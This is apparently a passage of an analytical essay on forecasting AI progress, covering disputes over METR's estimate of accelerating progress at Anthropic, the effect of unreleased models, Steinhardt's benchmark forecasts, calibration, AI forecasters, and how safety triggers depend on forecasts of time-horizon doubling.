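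*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) reaches a conclusion between Ord's and METR's. It redrew METR's chart with different models included and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits well. METR had argued against a jump with no change in the trend, but this fit includes both. Shlegeris replies to Ord that the chart was the main evidence METR was free to publish, but never its main reason for its conclusion. METR has said that the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR.

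In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may have begun large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. Each company's scores on the ordinary ECI accelerated once, to about twice their previous rate of increase. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also attributes the 2024 acceleration to reasoning models.

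METR partly agrees, since its account gives other causes a large role in late 2025. The dispute is about why Anthropic's progress has stayed fast, which Rodriguez argues a breakthrough or a hiring spree can't explain. But OpenAI's faster rate also lasted, and nobody attributes that to help from AI, since the AI agents of 2024 were too weak. A better training method could produce a lasting speedup without any feedback loop.

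If reasoning training is the main cause of the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its present rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If the feedback loop is the main cause and diminishing returns are mild, the rate should rise further as AI takes on more research. About a year of data since October 2025 is too little to tell whether the doubled rate is steady or still rising.

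The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's finding using public data, but Rodriguez reports that he came away convinced. Naam still doubts forecasts of imminent superintelligence. He finds that the length of real research tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's time horizons would predict. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published comparable figures. His result and METR's could both be true, since they concern different companies and METR's index contains tidier tasks.

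### Models that outsiders cannot see

Much of the new evidence came from models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express reports that the company finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. An earlier Anthropic document had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models.

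According to thezvi, a reader who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The newer, unreleased internal models make that argument much harder to defend. An outsider in October could therefore have analysed every public score correctly and still reached the wrong conclusion about the trend.

A delay between internal use and release matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a company uses each model internally for four months before releasing it, so outsiders are four months of progress behind. If the company starts to move twice as fast, the same delay leaves them behind by what used to be eight months of progress. This is a particular problem for forecasters who model the feedback loop, because the model speeding up research is the one the company hasn't yet released.

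Unreleased models are sometimes only slightly ahead of released ones. dprkay points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's chart as models Anthropic released, and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That gap is about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace, though Model 4 was further ahead.

METR's next study, published on 20 November, covered only publicly available models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Outside forecasters can repeat such tests without a company's permission, but the results won't show what the next unreleased model can do.

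## Which forecasting practices have reduced the errors?

Jacob Steinhardt was among those who underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts of the best scores on both benchmarks as of 30 June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his distributions. This is some of the best evidence that a forecaster can become harder to surprise, although it comes from one person and one year.

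### Steinhardt's forecasts for 2023

In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022), Steinhardt describes an hour-long forecasting exercise with his research group. They listed considerations, looked up data, made forecasts and revised them after a discussion. The record on the MATH benchmark was 50.3%, and they estimated the next year's score in several ways.

| Assumption | MATH score in June 2023 |
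|---|---|
| Progress continues at 2.9 points a month | 85% |
| Progress slows to 60% of that pace | 71% |
| A large company makes the likely technical improvements | 71% |
| Nobody makes significant progress (12% chance) | 50% to 55% |

The forecasters assumed a slowdown because scores on other benchmarks had usually risen more slowly after a big early jump. For the technical estimate, they looked for improvements that Google had not yet made to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers. A smaller version of Minerva found at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems. That was about 25 percentage points more than it scored by choosing its most common answer, so a better method of choosing could raise the score a great deal.

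The 12% came from counting publications. Leading language models had appeared about 1.7 times a year, and Steinhardt guessed that major papers on mathematical reasoning appeared about 1.1 times a year. If such events happen at random at a steady rate, the chance of a year with no new model is *e*^(−1.7), or 18%, and the chance of a year with no such paper is *e*^(−1.1), or 33%. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of a year with neither. Steinhardt settled on 12% because a year with few new models would probably also have few mathematics papers, and because developers might not test a new model on MATH.

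His combined median was 71%. He raised it to 73% because he had underestimated progress before and the Metaculus crowd expected 74%. He gave an 80% chance that the score would be between 55% and 90%.

DeepMind's Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%. Minerva was much better at the science and mathematics subjects, so a model with the strengths of both would already score about 74%. Another year of progress at three quarters of the old pace would raise that to 85%. Steinhardt's final median forecast was lower, at 82%, partly because there might be no new leading model that year.

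The result on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the result on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could have read his reasoning, yet the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. So Steinhardt's success on MMLU can't be explained only by the year being easy to predict.

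Two good results are weak evidence of calibration. Outcomes fall between a calibrated forecaster's 25th and 75th percentiles half the time, so two independent outcomes both do so 25% of the time. For someone whose forecasts were consistently one standard deviation too low, both would fall in that range about 11% of the time. The evidence therefore favours calibration over that bias by little more than 2 to 1, and by less in practice because versions of GPT-4 set both records, so the outcomes were not independent.

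Steinhardt's reasoning was also less accurate than his medians. He forgot that larger models would be trained on more data, which raised scores. He also overlooked that the next record holder might have less specialised mathematical training than Minerva, which probably lowered its score. OpenAI's researchers gained about 10 more points on MATH by training a model to pick out correct solutions, but the contest's rules excluded the data they used. With that gain, the result would have been near 80%, well above his median.

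We also can't tell from that year which parts of his method helped. His final upward adjustment on MATH raised his forecast from 71% to 73%, slightly further from the result. He made no such adjustment on MMLU, where it would have helped.

Steinhardt noticed that other experts' forecasts had also been better than he expected. The year before, he had judged experts by informal hallway conversations, but now he was looking at written probabilities, some with small prizes for accuracy. Writing down a number may make people think harder. But experts who volunteer to publish forecasts may also be better forecasters than those who don't.

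### Choosing and combining forecasters

Someone who can't improve their own forecasts might rely on people with good records. The Forecasting Research Institute tested how useful this is with the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports little difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. The tournament did distinguish skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, since members of the public scored about 1.8 standard deviations below the typical participant.

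Experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI questions, which is some reason to prefer specialists for short-term forecasts of AI. But short-run accuracy was unrelated to views of long-run risk, so it doesn't help much in deciding whose long-run views to trust. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow a test over eight years.

Taking the median of many forecasts helped more than choosing between the groups did, because one person's error often cancels another's. The median can't remove an error that nearly everyone shares, such as underestimating how fast AI will improve.

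### Todd's two corrections

Todd identifies two mistakes behind his low forecasts in 2025. One was that he doubted the faster trend that began in 2024, so he often forecast a value about halfway between it and the old trend.

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of one hour. In two years, the best horizon would be 11 hours if it doubled every seven months and 64 hours if it doubled every four. A forecaster can give each trend a probability instead of averaging them to 26 hours (the midpoint in doublings), which neither trend predicts. If she starts at 50% for each, and measurements are usually accurate to within a factor of two, a result exactly on the faster trend would raise that trend's probability to about 70% if it came after six months, or 96% if it came after a year.

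Combining growth curves in a forecast helps only if the right curve is included and given enough weight. AI Futures simulated many possible paths, but in August 2026 it gave very little weight to the acceleration it later inferred at Anthropic.

Todd's other mistake was to treat a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as if it were a rise from 10% to 12%. On the logistic scale, the first rise is about three and a half times as much progress. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while assuming steady progress on the logistic scale gives 42%.

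Todd says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is plausible because both corrections have a clear rationale, but the improvement is his own assessment. At least one of his later estimates was too high. His figure for Claude Mythos's 80% horizon was about twice what METR measured.

### Other ways to reduce errors

#### Shorter horizons and frequent updates

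A mistake about the rate of progress causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. If forecasters can't tell whether horizons double every four months or every seven, the two rates give forecasts that differ by a factor of 2.4 after one year and 14.5 after three.

Forecasters in other fields also do better over short periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters looking 300 days ahead did as well as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. On AI, the AI Digest survey's one-year benchmark forecasts were mostly good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But a short deadline doesn't guarantee accuracy, since AI Futures' August forecast was inaccurate even though it looked less than three months ahead.

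Forecasters can correct an old forecast quickly by updating it when a surprising result comes out. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They had not anticipated Minerva, and by the final stage they had raised their forecasts a lot. One participant cited the misses in Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

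#### Wider intervals

A forecaster can use past results to check whether her intervals are too narrow. If only five of the last ten outcomes fell inside her 80% intervals, and her errors follow a normal distribution, the intervals should have been almost twice as wide. Ten outcomes are too few to estimate that factor precisely, and wider intervals won't correct a median that is always too low.

Practice seems to have helped Steinhardt. His median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the 80% median of the AI experts in the tournament, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, compared with their 95%. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. Results should exceed the 95th percentile of calibrated forecasts 5% of the time. The comparison uses a later forecast instead of the actual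 result, so it is only suggestive.

#### Separate forecasts of inputs

Forecasters can predict spending, computing power and training loss first, and then estimate what abilities will follow. Sarma and colleagues think the first step is more reliable, because hardware costs constrain computing power, investors risk their own money and scaling laws have been fairly regular. Separate forecasts also make it easier to find the source of an error. After GPT-4 came out, Steinhardt could see that he had been right to expect larger general-purpose models to raise MMLU scores, but had underestimated by how much.

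Predicting abilities from inputs is still the hard part. Even a perfect forecast of computing power would not have predicted the faster growth in time horizons that began in 2024.

#### Access to unreleased results

One participant in the Hypermind contest and the 2022 tournament knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and he withdrew from that question. People inside a company can use confidential results to make better forecasts, but they often can't share what they know, so public forecasts may leave out the best-informed forecasters.

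Access to internal data can also change an outsider's view, as it did when METR studied Anthropic's. According to *AI #197*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and announced that it will allow some form of outside evaluators inside the company. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. Outsiders can use these figures to see whether training is improving faster, but not to predict which abilities the next model will have.

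### Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

Language models have recently become strong forecasters. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions about politics, economics and other subjects. It used the Brier score, which for yes-or-no questions is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135. A human crowd scored 0.149 in an earlier study, but on different questions. The models were significantly less accurate than Metaculus' expert forecasters. Lu extended the trend and estimated that models would match superforecasters on such questions before May 2027.

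AI systems may have matched superforecasters by July 2026. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. This doesn't prove that they were equally good, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has had to estimate how superforecasters would perform on newer questions. It planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

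On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had reported in July that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning. Forecasters had thus underestimated AI even at forecasting, though one 15% event is not very surprising.

The Cup covers events up to four months away, and its human entrants may not be the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company calls such tournament wins "more like exhibition results". Before the July results, Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the benchmark's resolved questions favoured near-term subjects with plenty of data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the comparison,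 but its objection matters for anyone who wants to use AI to forecast human-level AI.

Evidence on forecasting AI progress itself is limited and discouraging. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

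Forecasting researchers disagree about why AI forecasts keep missing. Some think forecasters made one large error that affected many related questions, in which case future forecasts may be better. Others suspect the method good forecasters usually use, which is to start with how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for present conditions. That works for most subjects, but for AI it may be less accurate than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws. If so, AI systems that forecast in the usual way will make the same mistakes.

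Telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress doesn't seem to solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the forecaster raises all its AI forecasts without really working out what faster progress would imply. Developers can test an AI forecaster on past events by giving it only the information available at the time, but this is difficult for AI progress because a model trained in 2026 may already have read how the forecasts for 2024 turned out.

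### Planning for surprise

Governments and companies can also prepare for abilities to arrive at unexpected times. They can decide in advance which test result will trigger a safety measure, instead of scheduling it for a particular year. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. They recommend that labour policy respond to observed job losses, and warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

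The threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy is a trigger of this kind, because it doesn't depend on the year. But it also covers acceleration that Anthropic only expects, so the company needs a forecast to apply it.

Even a trigger based only on test results depends on a forecast, because someone has to decide how large the safety margin should be. In an invented example, a company believes that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 64 hours. It tests its best model every three months and needs five months to put safeguards in place. If the horizon passes the trigger just after a test, the safeguards won't be ready for eight months.

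| Horizon doubles every | Doublings in eight months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1 | 32 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 16 hours |
| 2 months | 4 | 4 hours |

If the company plans for a four-month doubling time but the horizon doubles every two months, AI could reach a horizon of 256 hours before the safeguards are ready. The company could also misjudge the danger level, or a single new model could jump past the whole margin. A trigger above 16 hours would also need better tests than METR's current ones.

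Still, the company only has to forecast progress over eight months, which is easier than predicting the date of human-level AI. It can shorten that period by preparing safeguards before it needs them. If they were ready to use immediately, the longest delay would be three months. The company could then set the trigger at about 23 hours instead of four, even with a two-month doubling time.
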